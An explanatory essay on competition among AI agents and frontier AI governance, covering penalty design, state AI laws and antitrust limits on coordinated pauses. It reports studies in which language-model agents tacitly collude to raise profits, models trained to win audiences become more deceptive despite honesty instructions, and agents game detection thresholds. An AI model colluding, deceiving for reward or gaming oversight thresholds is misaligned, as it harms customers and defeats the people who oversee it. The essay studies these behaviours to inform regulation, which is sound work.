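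Agents can coordinate even when their moves are their only way to communicate. In a 2004 rerun of a famous tournament in which programs play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, a team from the University of Southampton entered 60 of the 223 programs. Each opened with a fixed sequence of moves that identified it to the others. When two Southampton programs met, one sacrificed its own score by cooperating while the other defected, which gave the defector 5 points a round instead of the 3 that each would get if both cooperated. They defected against programs they didn't recognise, to keep rivals' scores down. Southampton took the top three places, and many of its other programs finished near the bottom.

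A limit of one program per team, unlike a ban on messages, would have stopped this if the organisers could tell who owned each program. Markets for AI agents have the same problem on a larger scale, because copying an agent costs almost nothing.

### When winning rewards deception

Collusion weakens competition, but strong competition can make agents less honest. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, optimised language models to win over simulated audiences in three settings. The models became more successful and less truthful at the same time:

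| Setting | Gain in success | Change in conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Selling products | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% more vote share | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

This happened even though the models were explicitly instructed to remain truthful, probably because training reinforced the answers the audience chose, so a false claim that won customers was rewarded. The percentages are relative increases, so disinformation on social media could still be rare after nearly tripling. Simulated audiences may also be easier to fool than people, who can return a bad product or stop trusting a seller.

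Instructing a model to be honest prohibits lying but does not enforce the prohibition. To change what the models learn, the penalty for a detected lie, such as losing the sale, would have to outweigh what the lie gains. But a misleading claim is much harder to define than a price, because an advertisement can mislead through what it leaves out even when every sentence in it is true.

Engineers at Sony AI faced a similar problem with GT Sophy, an agent that learned to race in the video game Gran Turismo. Drivers must not cause avoidable collisions, but stewards often have to judge who was at fault, and the engineers could not turn the whole standard into a formula. They penalised Sophy for any collision, whoever caused it, and added further penalties for contact that stewards would probably condemn, such as hitting a car from behind. Such an agent drives recklessly if the penalties are too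 small and gives way whenever a rival comes near if they are too large. In 2021 Sophy lost its first team race against leading human players 70 points to 86. After more work, it won the rematch 104 to 52, with human stewards still judging the incidents that the formula could not settle.

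## Penalties and what makes a prohibition hold

A competitor that cares only about profit will keep to a rule if a breach costs it at least as much, on average, as it gains. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, write this deterrence condition as

pS ≥ Δπ.

Here Δπ is the extra profit that a breach brings in each round, p is the chance that the breach leads to a penalty, and S is the size of the penalty, including any business lost during a suspension.

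In Lin and colleagues' market, for example, dividing up the products raises each firm's profit from 1,444 to 1,800 a round, so Δπ is 356. If inspectors have a 30% chance of catching the firm in each round, the penalty has to be at least 356/0.3, or about 1,190. At 10%, it has to be at least 3,560, almost two rounds' profit. The minimum is the same for a breach that continues until inspectors find it, because at 10% a round that takes ten rounds on average, and the firm gains 3,560 in that time.

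### Delay and doubtful verdicts

Detection does not always lead to a penalty, and the penalty may come late. Suppose a breach is worth 100 to a company:

| What follows the breach | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| Inspectors always detect it, and the company pays at once | 100 |
| Inspectors detect it half the time | 200 |
| In addition, a court finds against the company in only 60% of detected cases | 333 |
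| In addition, the company pays three years later and discounts future money by 10% a year | 444 |
| The same delay, but the company discounts future money by 30% a year | 732 |

A company that expects the market to be decided within a few years might well discount at the higher rate.

Courts can also punish the innocent. This weakens deterrence, because a company that may have to pay anyway gains less by complying. If a guilty company has a 30% chance of paying and an innocent one a 10% chance, a breach adds only 20 percentage points to the risk. The immediate penalty needed to deter a breach worth 100 then rises from 333 to 500.

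Larger penalties can make up for weak detection only to a point, since no company can pay more than it owns. Suppose a breach would raise a company's value by half and the chance of a penalty is 30%. To deter the breach, the penalty would have to be about 1.67 times the company's original value, but the company would be worth only 1.5 times that value after the breach. A rule-maker would then have to improve detection or take away the gain, for example by ordering the company to withdraw the forbidden model.

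### A written ban and an enforced one

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested whether AI agents respond to penalties. They used Lin and colleagues' market of two firms and two products. In three set-ups, both firms used the same language model (GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash), and in the other three they used two different ones. The researchers prompted each agent to maximise long-run profit and showed it the last 30 rounds. The agents kept notes but could not message each other.

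Each set-up ran 15 times under each of three regimes, which makes 90 runs per regime:

- **No rule.** The agents simply pursued profit.
- **A written ban.** The prompt prohibited coordinating output with the competitor, restricting output to raise prices, and specialising in one product while leaving the other to the competitor. It warned that someone might be monitoring the firm's decisions, but no penalty ever followed.
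- **An enforced rulebook.** A published file listed each status a firm could have, what would change that status, and the penalties that went with it.

Under the rulebook, a simple program with no language model in it checked the firms' quantities for four warning signs. These were sudden changes in the same direction, quantities that stayed unusually alike, one firm dominating a product, and one firm concentrating on a single product. A second program then applied an escalating series of penalties:

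| Step | Consequence | Way back |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | A public notice, with no cost | The warning expires |
| Fine | 35%, then 75%, then 100% of the round's profit, and at least $200 | Two clean rounds earn a credit, which lowers the fine by one level |
| Suspension | No production for a fixed time, such as five rounds | The suspension ends |

In every round, the prompt gave both firms their own status, their rival's status and instructions for recovering. Apart from suspensions, the system never changed a firm's decisions.

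The first steps are too mild to deter on their own. A warning carries no fine. A fine of 35% on a profit of 1,800 is 630, which outweighs the gain of 356 only if the firm has to pay it in at least 57% of rounds. The highest fine outweighs the gain if the firm has to pay it in at least 20% of rounds. Gradual escalation therefore suits a market where each round's gain is small, but not a race that a single breach can decide.

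Each run received a collusion score from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe). The score depends on how much each firm concentrates on one product, and how much one firm dominates each product, relative to the competitive equilibrium. With the costs Lin and colleagues used, a competitive firm already devotes about 64% of its output to the product that costs it less to make. If both firms specialise equally, the score reaches 2 when that share is about 67%, 3 at about 74% and 4 at about 84%.

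| | No rule | Written ban | Enforced rulebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion (4) | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion (3 or 4) | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The written ban brought no reliable improvement. It lowered the average score from 3.20 to 2.40 when both firms used Grok-4 Fast, but raised it from 2.93 to 3.60 when both used GPT-5 Mini. The enforced rulebook lowered the score in all six set-ups.

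The agents did not always obey the rulebook. Over the 90 runs, the system issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and only nine runs had none of these. The system also rejected 244 requests for a suspension because the firms had not coordinated for enough consecutive rounds.

The experiment's main weakness is that the detector and the collusion score use the same two measures of concentration. Agents that learn to satisfy the detector will tend to score well, whether or not customers benefit. Suppose each firm in Lin and colleagues' market made 30 units of each product. The price would be 70, as high as if they had divided the market completely, and each firm would earn 1,500 instead of the competitive 1,444. Yet the collusion score would be 0. The detector might flag the unusual similarity between the firms' quantities, but the score does not take it into account. The main results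 cover concentration and profits rather than prices, and fines account for some of the fall in profits, so it is unclear how much customers gained.

The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the penalties. Agents under the rulebook received a fresh notice in every round, with advice to diversify across products, while agents under the written ban saw the same text throughout. A fourth regime with the notices but no fines would have shown how much the fines mattered. The team chose the fines and detection thresholds in pilot runs before collecting the final data, so the result shows what a well-tuned rulebook can do in a two-firm market that its designers know well. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues warn that agents may learn to game fixed thresholds.

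### When strict rules changed nothing

Another simulation, in *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (Aiersilan and Savitt, 2026), seems to support the opposite conclusion. It modelled small groups of agents that propose deals to one another. The program estimates the probability that each deal is harmful from signs such as progress on the task and the amount of rework. The harm score is the average of this probability over all accepted deals.

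Without rules, harm was 0.300 and welfare was 181.38. The strict regime had a 10% transaction tax, random audits of a quarter of deals, reputations that faded over time, and a temporary freeze on any agent whose own harm score passed 0.35. Under this regime, harm was again 0.300, but welfare fell 40.2% to 108.50.

The two groups differed in more than their rules. The group without rules had three honest agents, one opportunist and one deceiver. The strictly governed group also had a second opportunist and an agent designed to do as much harm as possible. The payoffs differed too. Keeping harm at 0.300 in the group with the worse mix of agents may have been a partial success.

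Aiersilan and Savitt also changed one rule at a time within the strict regime, which is a fairer test:

| Change | Harm | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Audits: from none to half of all deals | 0.299 to 0.300 | 112 to 107 |
| Transaction tax: from 0% to 30% | 0.294 to 0.313 | 136 to 72 |
| Freeze threshold: from 0.80 to 0.35 | 0.327 to 0.300 | 147 to 109 |

Only the freeze reduced harm. Most of the agents follow fixed scripts, so a tax or a fine takes their money without changing what they do, while a freeze removes them for a while. But with a threshold of 0.20, harm rose to 0.335 and welfare fell to 38, perhaps because the rule froze useful agents too.

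The clearest case is a charge for the expected harm of each deal. As the charge rose from zero to the full amount, harm stayed at 0.315 while welfare fell in a straight line from 262 to −68. Since the agents' behaviour did not change, the whole fall must be due to the charges themselves. A real government could spend that money on something useful, so the welfare figures overstate the loss to society.

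In a companion simulation, combining the full charge with adaptive standards for accepting a deal lowered harm by 34% and raised welfare by 137%. The deterrence condition applies only to competitors that can notice a penalty and respond to it, which included the language models in the Cournot market but not the scripted agents.

Agents that do respond to a rule may adapt to its exact wording. One of Aiersilan and Savitt's scenarios included "threshold dancers", agents that aim to stay just on the permitted side of the freeze threshold. That group had the highest welfare of all, 354.80, but its harm score was 0.353.

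### Punishment without an authority

Both simulations had a central system that could impose penalties. Rival states have no such authority above them and would have to punish one another, as would agents with different owners on an open network.

Sun, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *A Regulation Enforcement Solution for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied boycotts as a penalty, using five learning agents that gather apples on a grid. A tree dies if the agents take too many apples from it, so a rule forbids taking more than three at a time. Four agents obey, and the fifth takes up to five. A detector identifies the rule-breaker, and the other four then boycott it, for example by taking apples it would otherwise have gathered. To produce the boycott, the researchers changed each of the four agents' rewards to its own harvest minus B times the rule-breaker's harvest, where B sets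 the strength of the boycott.

| Strength of the boycott (B) | Apples for each obedient agent | Apples for the rule-breaker |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 976.0 | 1,063.3 |
| 0.5 | 963.8 | 1,013.9 |
| 1 | 949.5 | 891.7 |
| 2 | 909.9 | 818.0 |

If all five agents obey, each collects 984.7 apples, so a boycott of strength 1 is enough to make cheating unprofitable. At that strength, the four obedient agents together lose about 106 apples, and the rule-breaker loses 172. At strength 2, the obedient agents together lose more than the rule-breaker does, 264 apples compared with 245.

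This also tempts each agent to obey the rule but leave the boycott to the other three, since it could then keep most of the roughly 26 apples it would lose by punishing. If every agent did the same, nobody would punish. Sun and colleagues avoid the problem by building the motivation to punish into the agents, and they assume that at least 80% of agents obey from the start. Engineers can arrange both in agents they control, but not in a rival's agents, and certainly not in a rival government.

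Strong offenders are harder to punish. In another version, the rule-breaker could gather apples twice as fast as the others, and the boycott needed a strength of 1.5 to make cheating unprofitable. Offenders who act together are harder to punish too. In a game with ten agents, eight always obeyed and boycotted rule-breakers at strength 2, while the other two could choose:

| | B obeys | B breaks the rule |
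|---|---|---|
| **A obeys** | 728, 728 | 683, 481 |
| **A breaks the rule** | 481, 683 | 678, 678 |

A lone offender loses a third of its harvest. If both break the rule, each gets 678, and either could get only 5 more by obeying alone. Mutual obedience is the only equilibrium, but because that gain is so small, a slightly weaker boycott might add a second equilibrium in which both break the rule.

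A boycott of an AI developer would have the same weaknesses. A chip maker that refused to supply the offender would lose a large customer to any rival chip maker that kept selling. In Han and colleagues' race models, too, developers that punish a rival slow themselves down. A public authority avoids the temptation to leave enforcement to others if all competitors have to pay for it. New York and Illinois plan to fund the administration of their AI laws this way, by charging each large developer a share of the cost.

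### What three state laws demand

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 place most of their duties on "large frontier developers", which are companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. Such a company must publish and follow a framework that explains how it handles catastrophic risks. It must also publish a report with each new frontier model, report serious safety incidents, and make no false statements about its safety work.

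| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | Not required | Not required | Required from 2028 |
| Highest fine for a first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Highest fine for each later violation | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |

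The penalty sections of the three laws set the fines (Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, the New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). In all three states, only the attorney general can seek the fines. New York and Illinois also forbid large developers to operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement, but the penalty for failing to file is only $1,000 a day.

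Earlier versions of SB 53 and the RAISE Act allowed fines ten times as large. Changes to SB 53 cut its maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The RAISE Act originally allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but an amendment cut these to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

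Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported in November. That is about $128,000 a minute, so New York's maximum penalty for a first violation equals about eight minutes of revenue, and its maximum for a later violation equals about 23 minutes.

The comparison shows that a company of this size could easily pay the fine, but whether the fine deters a particular breach depends on what the company would gain from it. A developer gains little by failing to publish a document, so $1 million may be enough to get the document published. Concealing an incident can be worth far more. If the news would cost Anthropic 1% of a quarter's revenue, hiding it would save $170 million in sales. Even if detection were certain, a $3 million fine would be far too small to outweigh that gain, unless a court counted dozens of separate violations.

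### What the fines leave out

Besides a fine, a developer could face an injunction, a court order to stop doing something. An injunction that stopped Anthropic's sales for a week would cost it about $1.3 billion in revenue, over 400 times New York's highest fine. An earlier text of the RAISE Act, preserved in Counsel Stack's *N.Y. General Business § 1422* (2026), expressly allowed injunctions, but the penalty section that takes effect in January mentions only fines. Both the New York and Illinois acts state that they do not limit remedies under other laws, so the attorney general may be able to seek an injunction on another basis.

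The same clause affects people harmed by an AI system, who cannot sue under the New York or Illinois act itself but can still bring a claim under ordinary liability law. New York's act also preserves the developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible. The law firm Steptoe notes that in California, employees who suffer retaliation for reporting a danger can sue the company. Steptoe also lists lost public goodwill as a risk of non-compliance.

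Damages or lost customers could easily cost a large developer more than the fine, but these costs are hard to predict and arise only if the breach becomes known. The laws may do more good by raising the chance that a breach is discovered than by raising the penalty. Illinois requires auditors to have no financial interest in the developer, to see unredacted versions of its published documents, and to report any important departure from the law's requirements. The developer must then publish the report, with redactions where necessary.

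None of the three laws limits how fast a developer may improve its models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that states have passed bills close to what the industry already does, while stricter ones have failed. California's governor vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. The newer bills in California, New York and Illinois do not include that requirement.

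A developer could write a speed limit into its own framework, and exceeding it would then be a violation. But this gives companies a reason to promise little, since a vague framework is hard to violate. A company could also change the framework before exceeding its limit. Illinois requires it to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but not to get permission.

The lead sponsors of the three laws have asked for something stronger. On 3 September, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) wrote in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. They called on developers to negotiate a pacing framework at once and let third parties verify it, because AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act. Their statement proposes no penalty for a developer that breaks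 the agreement.

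## Fairness, incumbents and antitrust law

The state lawmakers want developers to negotiate a pacing framework, which would be an agreement between competitors to supply less or to supply later. American antitrust law usually forbids such agreements. One reason is that customers can lose more than the firms gain, as they did in the Cournot game when a cap on output raised both firms' profits.

### What the Sherman Act forbids

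Section 1 of the Sherman Act, passed in 1890, prohibits "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so courts read the section as banning only unreasonable restraints.

Courts judge most agreements under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harms competition. The companies can then show that it also helps competition, for example by making a new product possible. If they succeed, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have brought the same benefit.

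A few kinds of agreement are illegal per se, meaning that courts condemn them without considering the companies' reasons. Price-fixing is the standard example, and agreements to limit output are usually illegal per se too. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a court might treat a coordinated pause the same way, because it takes the form of an agreement between competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

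He quotes *NCAA v. Board of Regents*, a 1984 Supreme Court case about televised college football, for the principle that courts ordinarily condemn output limits per se. In that case, however, the Court applied the rule of reason because a sports league cannot exist unless its members agree on some rules, though it still ruled against the NCAA. AI developers could hardly argue that they need such an agreement, since they already build and sell models without one.

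Even under the rule of reason, safety may not count as a benefit. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a society of engineers had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price. It argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because Congress, by passing the Sherman Act, had already decided that competition produces better results. A defendant therefore could not argue that competition was bad for its industry. The claim that racing makes AI dangerous is the same kind of argument.

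Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who had bought nothing. The second reason is weaker, because a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer. The harm from AI could be much larger, but nobody knows whether a court would give that any weight.

Cooperation that helps customers choose is easier to defend. If developers agree on a common test for dangerous capabilities, buyers can compare models, which may strengthen competition. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists other forms of cooperation, including testing one another's models, sharing reports of near-misses and sharing computing power for safety work. None of these requires developers to sell less, but rivals that exchange confidential information take some legal risk.

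### Why a stronger pause is riskier in court

In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed what Felstead considers the most developed scheme for a coordinated pause:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses further work on it.
3. The other developers receive a notice and pause work on similar models.
4. Researchers investigate the dangerous capability and find safeguards.
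5. Work resumes once the models meet safety thresholds set in advance.

The scheme can take several forms, which differ in how firmly they bind developers:

| Version | What rivals can rely on | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Only what they can see | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor | The auditor's tests and decisions | Moderate |
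| The developers sign an agreement with one another | Promises, checks and perhaps penalties | High, possibly illegal per se |
| A law requires the pause | The government's enforcement | Very low |

Antitrust law lets a company slow down on its own, as Anthropic did on 30 November. It also generally lets companies watch one another and respond. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, that can be enough to sustain pacing if each firm sees the other's progress quickly. But a company that slows down has no protection if its rivals carry on. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, published an open letter asking all developers to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused.

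A formal agreement gives developers more confidence in one another. It would specify when to pause, whom to notify, how to check compliance and what happens to a developer that cheats. As Felstead points out, a plaintiff could use each of these clauses to prove that an agreement exists and what its terms are.

In the version with a common auditor, developers promise their rivals nothing directly. But one developer's failed test still stops another's work, so a court might find an agreement among them despite their separate contracts. The appeals court that revived the lawsuit against the Atlantic City hotels reasoned similarly about the hotels' separate dealings with the pricing platform. Developers could lower the risk by pausing only in response to their own test results. But that would defeat the purpose of the third step, which is for a dangerous discovery at one company to stop similar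 work at the others.

If an agreement to stop training breaks antitrust law, courts will generally refuse to enforce it, so a developer could not collect damages from a partner that secretly kept training.

### The consumers' lawsuit

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that they want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They argue that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition, and that subscribers therefore get less for their money.

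The complaint in *Buist v. Anthropic* relies almost entirely on public statements and press reports, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). The complaint cites no leaked emails, minutes or confidential witnesses. It treats Amodei's essay as an offer and the replies by Altman, Musk and Hassabis as acceptance. It does not claim that the companies' fears are fake, and sincere fears would be no defence anyway if a court treated the alleged agreement as illegal per se.

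Amodei had written that certain safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver from the government. The complaint cites this as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk, and it cites Altman's statement that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption as evidence of intent. A company that asks in public whether a plan is legal could therefore have the question used against it. However, the plaintiffs say they don't object to companies requesting regulation or an exemption, or to any company slowing down on its own.

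The case has two obvious weaknesses. Amodei's essay set no speed, date or limit, and the replies backed different arrangements, so a court may find general approval of an idea but no agreement to carry it out. The subscribers also have to show that they lost something, by estimating the value of improvements that nobody made. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. This may be the most useful fact for the subscribers because it is evidence of direct contact, though not of an agreement to slow down.

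Even a weak case could deter cooperation, because a company that loses an antitrust suit pays three times the damage. Suppose companies agreed to a slowdown that made a subscription worth $1 a month less to 30 million subscribers for six months. The damage would be $180 million and the award $540 million, which is 180 times the largest fine for violating New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act.

The plaintiffs also want an injunction and a jury trial. No ruling in the case had become public by early December.

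### The request for an exemption

The Justice Department had already warned the companies. In April, Omeed Assefi, the acting head of its antitrust division, said he wanted America to be a giant in AI but did not want companies "running afoul of information-sharing and collaboration", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

Congress was already considering a bill to permit some cooperation. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) on 23 July and presented it as a defence against Chinese espionage. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) describes sharing information about threats and coordinating defences, and includes endorsements from Google, the Heritage Foundation and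 several AI safety groups. It does not mention that the bill would also let competitors agree to delay AI development.

The text does so in one sentence. Companies could make agreements that delay or limit the release, use, development, training or testing of AI, on these conditions:

- The agreement's exclusive purpose must be to reduce a listed security risk. Other purposes may account for no more than an insubstantial part of it.
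- The companies must first send the Justice Department a written notice that describes the risk and the planned restriction.
- If anyone sues, the companies have to prove that they acted in good faith and for that purpose alone.

The listed risks include theft of models by hostile states, help with building biological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control, and AI self-improvement that makes one of these outcomes substantially more likely. Most of the pacing proposals would therefore qualify in principle.

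Proving an exclusive purpose could be difficult. Training frontier models is very expensive, so a joint delay would save every participant money, and a plaintiff would argue that this saving was a second purpose. The companies might win, but only after years of litigation, which the exemption was meant to prevent.

The bill is also loose in other respects. The companies have to notify the Justice Department of their plan but don't need its approval. The notice stays secret, so customers might never learn why a model was late. The bill sets no time limit on a delay. Although the senators' announcement says the bill explicitly prohibits price-fixing and market division, the clause that mentions them applies only to sharing information and assistance. A pact to divide up the market would still fail the test of exclusive purpose, but the bill would be clearer if the clause covered both kinds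 of cooperation.

If the companies prove their purpose, the Attorney General can stop an agreement only by showing that it would probably increase AI security risks overall, and harm to customers would not be enough. A pause might increase security risks, for example, if it let a Chinese developer take the lead.

Schnabel and Crane (2026) support the bill in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* because it would keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on security risks. A House amendment dated 18 June contains a similar exemption (House Rules Committee, 2026). Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had also secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year.

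After the September essay, the request became far more controversial. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, told a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both safety regulation and an exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The two requests are easier to reconcile than he suggested, because an exemption would let companies begin slowing down before Congress passed a law requiring it, and they would no longer need the exemption once it did.

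The companies took their request to both Congress and federal regulators. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the request as one for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, which is more than the waiver for safety conversations that Amodei requested in his essay. A moat, in business, is an advantage that keeps competitors out. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) likewise calls the request a ruse.

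No exemption had become law by early December. AIP's page tracking the Senate bill, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026), lists no action since the bill was introduced.

### Other ways to make a pause legal

Developers and governments have several alternatives, but few of them would have prevented the lawsuit that consumers actually filed:

| Route | Protection from a lawsuit by customers | Main difficulty |
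|---|---|---|
| A law that requires a pause | Nearly complete | Congress has to agree on the limit |
| An exemption like the Senate bill's | Only if the companies prove their purpose | The trial may take years |
| Guidance from the antitrust agencies | None directly | The agencies can withdraw it |
| A review of one specific plan | None directly | It covers only the plan as described |
| A process run by the government | Depends on whether the government orders the limit | The government has to want one |
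| Separate contracts with an auditor | Partial | A court may infer an agreement |

Felstead calls a statute the cleanest solution but thinks it is the least likely one in the near term. If Congress required developers to stop when a model crossed a set capability threshold, a company that stopped would be obeying the law rather than conspiring.

In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked experts whether safety cooperation needs an exemption from antitrust law. Its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) quotes seven anonymous answers. Four favour guidance without an exemption, two would leave the law as it is, and one would accept either an exemption or guidance. Several doubt that Congress would write a good exemption. One notes the "long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications".

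Companies could also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a particular plan. The FTC issues similar advisory opinions. But guidance and letters do not bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general, so *Buist* could have gone ahead even with either in place. Guidance or a letter might still influence a judge, especially if it explained when a pause should be analyzed under the rule of reason.

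This may be a good time for new guidance. The agencies' guidelines on cooperation between competitors applied from 2000 until 2024, and in 2026 the agencies opened a joint inquiry into possible new ones. *CEI Comments on Collaboration Guidelines Request for Information*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, called the inquiry a welcome step. The Mercatus Center asked for rules that cover shared AI standards and safety testing. Both groups favour free markets, and neither asked for permission to pause development. Guidance on testing would be much easier to write than guidance on a pause.

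In a government-run process such as the White House Accord, each developer would make its commitments to officials rather than to its rivals. Informal government encouragement may not protect developers from antitrust liability, though. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled that officials' tacit approval did not excuse oil companies' scheme to raise prices. The *Buist* complaint similarly alleges that no agency compelled the companies to slow down.

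Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law already leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate about a waiver suggests. That is probably true of testing, common standards and incident reports, but it is much less clear for an agreement to slow down, the only one of these that badly needs the waiver.

### Do limits protect the leaders?

Critics who call pacing regulatory capture have a serious argument, because a limit can help the leading companies in three ways.

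A limit on how fast capabilities may improve can freeze the ranking of competitors. Suppose the leader has a capability score of 180 and a rival has 160, and a rule lets each gain at most 10 points a year. If both gain the full amount, after two years they have 200 and 180, and the rival is still 20 points behind. Without the rule, the rival might have overtaken the leader with a better idea.

It also brings costs that are as high for small companies as for large ones. If an annual audit costs $5 million, it would take a tenth of the revenue of a start-up that brings in $50 million a year, while a developer with revenue of $17 billion a quarter would hardly notice the expense.

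Leading companies also help to write the rules, since they have most of the expertise. Enterprise DNA's *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Writing the Rules They Must Clear* (2026) describes a TechTimes investigation into an executive order of 2 June, which created a classified process for testing frontier models. The investigation found that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI were helping to design the criteria that determine which models the government examines before release. The five companies' existing models had already passed. The companies had an opportunity to bend the criteria in their favour, though this second-hand account does not show that they did.

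Rule-makers can meet some of these objections by setting a ceiling instead of a speed limit. If nobody may exceed a score of 180, the rival in the example catches up with the leader after two years. A waiting period that applies only to the most capable models also lets rivals catch up. Such rules are fairer to followers, but not necessarily safer. Felstead quotes a warning from Anthropic that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it "lets the least cautious actors catch up technologically". With more developers at the frontier, there are also more that could cause an accident.

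The law can exempt small companies from these costs. The start-up above falls below the revenue threshold in the three state laws, so it would not have to pay for an audit. But revenue is a poor measure of danger. A laboratory with billions from investors and no product would be exempt even if it built the most capable model in the world. Rule-makers could cover it by basing the threshold on computing spending instead of revenue, which would still exempt most start-ups.

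The companies' requests do not fully fit the theory of capture either. Anthropic has asked lawmakers to lower the compute threshold in a way it expects to affect itself more than most of its rivals. President Trump, whose administration accused the companies of using regulation to keep out competitors, also said that strong regulation would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". The same rule could have both effects only if it ruined some of the leading companies and protected the others.

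There is less agreement on whether the leaders have a secure position to protect. In March, Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, said that concentration did not seem to be a problem in AI. Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026) quotes him as saying that the United States had at least five frontier developers, whose models overtook one another every week. This rivalry shows how much customers could lose from a slowdown. It also means that no company could be sure of being ahead when a freeze began, though a company that happened to be ahead would have a strong reason to want one soon.

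The main reply to the charge of favouritism is that a race can hurt followers as well. Armstrong and colleagues' model shows how. Take two teams that know each other's capability, with the leader ahead by 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, so that each team considers a safe win by its rival half as good as its own. If the leader were very safe, the follower could overtake it by taking more risk. The leader prevents this by lowering its own safety to 0.4, the level at which overtaking no longer pays. The leader then wins, but its AI works only 40% of the time. A rule could force both teams to be fully safe instead:

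| | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Full safety required | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Both teams gain, and the leader gains twice as much. Such a rule does favour the leader, as critics say, but that alone is not a reason for the follower to oppose it. A follower with an enmity of 1 places no value on a rival's win, so it gets 0 with or without the rule. In the model, the follower also has no chance of winning even without a rule, whereas real followers sometimes overtake leaders. A follower that gave up a good chance of winning would want something in return, such as access to the leader's safety research.

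### Bans on copying a rival's model

In distillation, a trailing developer sends a leading model many questions and trains its own model on the answers, which costs far less than developing the same abilities independently. Leading American developers' terms of service forbid customers to do this.

A ban on distillation formally applies to everyone, but it doesn't restrict the leader, which has no better model to copy. It restricts followers, including small American companies and universities, although Chinese developers attract most of the attention. The Senate bill treats systematic querying to distill a model as unauthorised access, and lists distillation by a hostile state among the risks that companies may cooperate against. It would not make distillation a crime. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a separate bill from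 October that would have NIST, a federal standards agency, help developers defend themselves.

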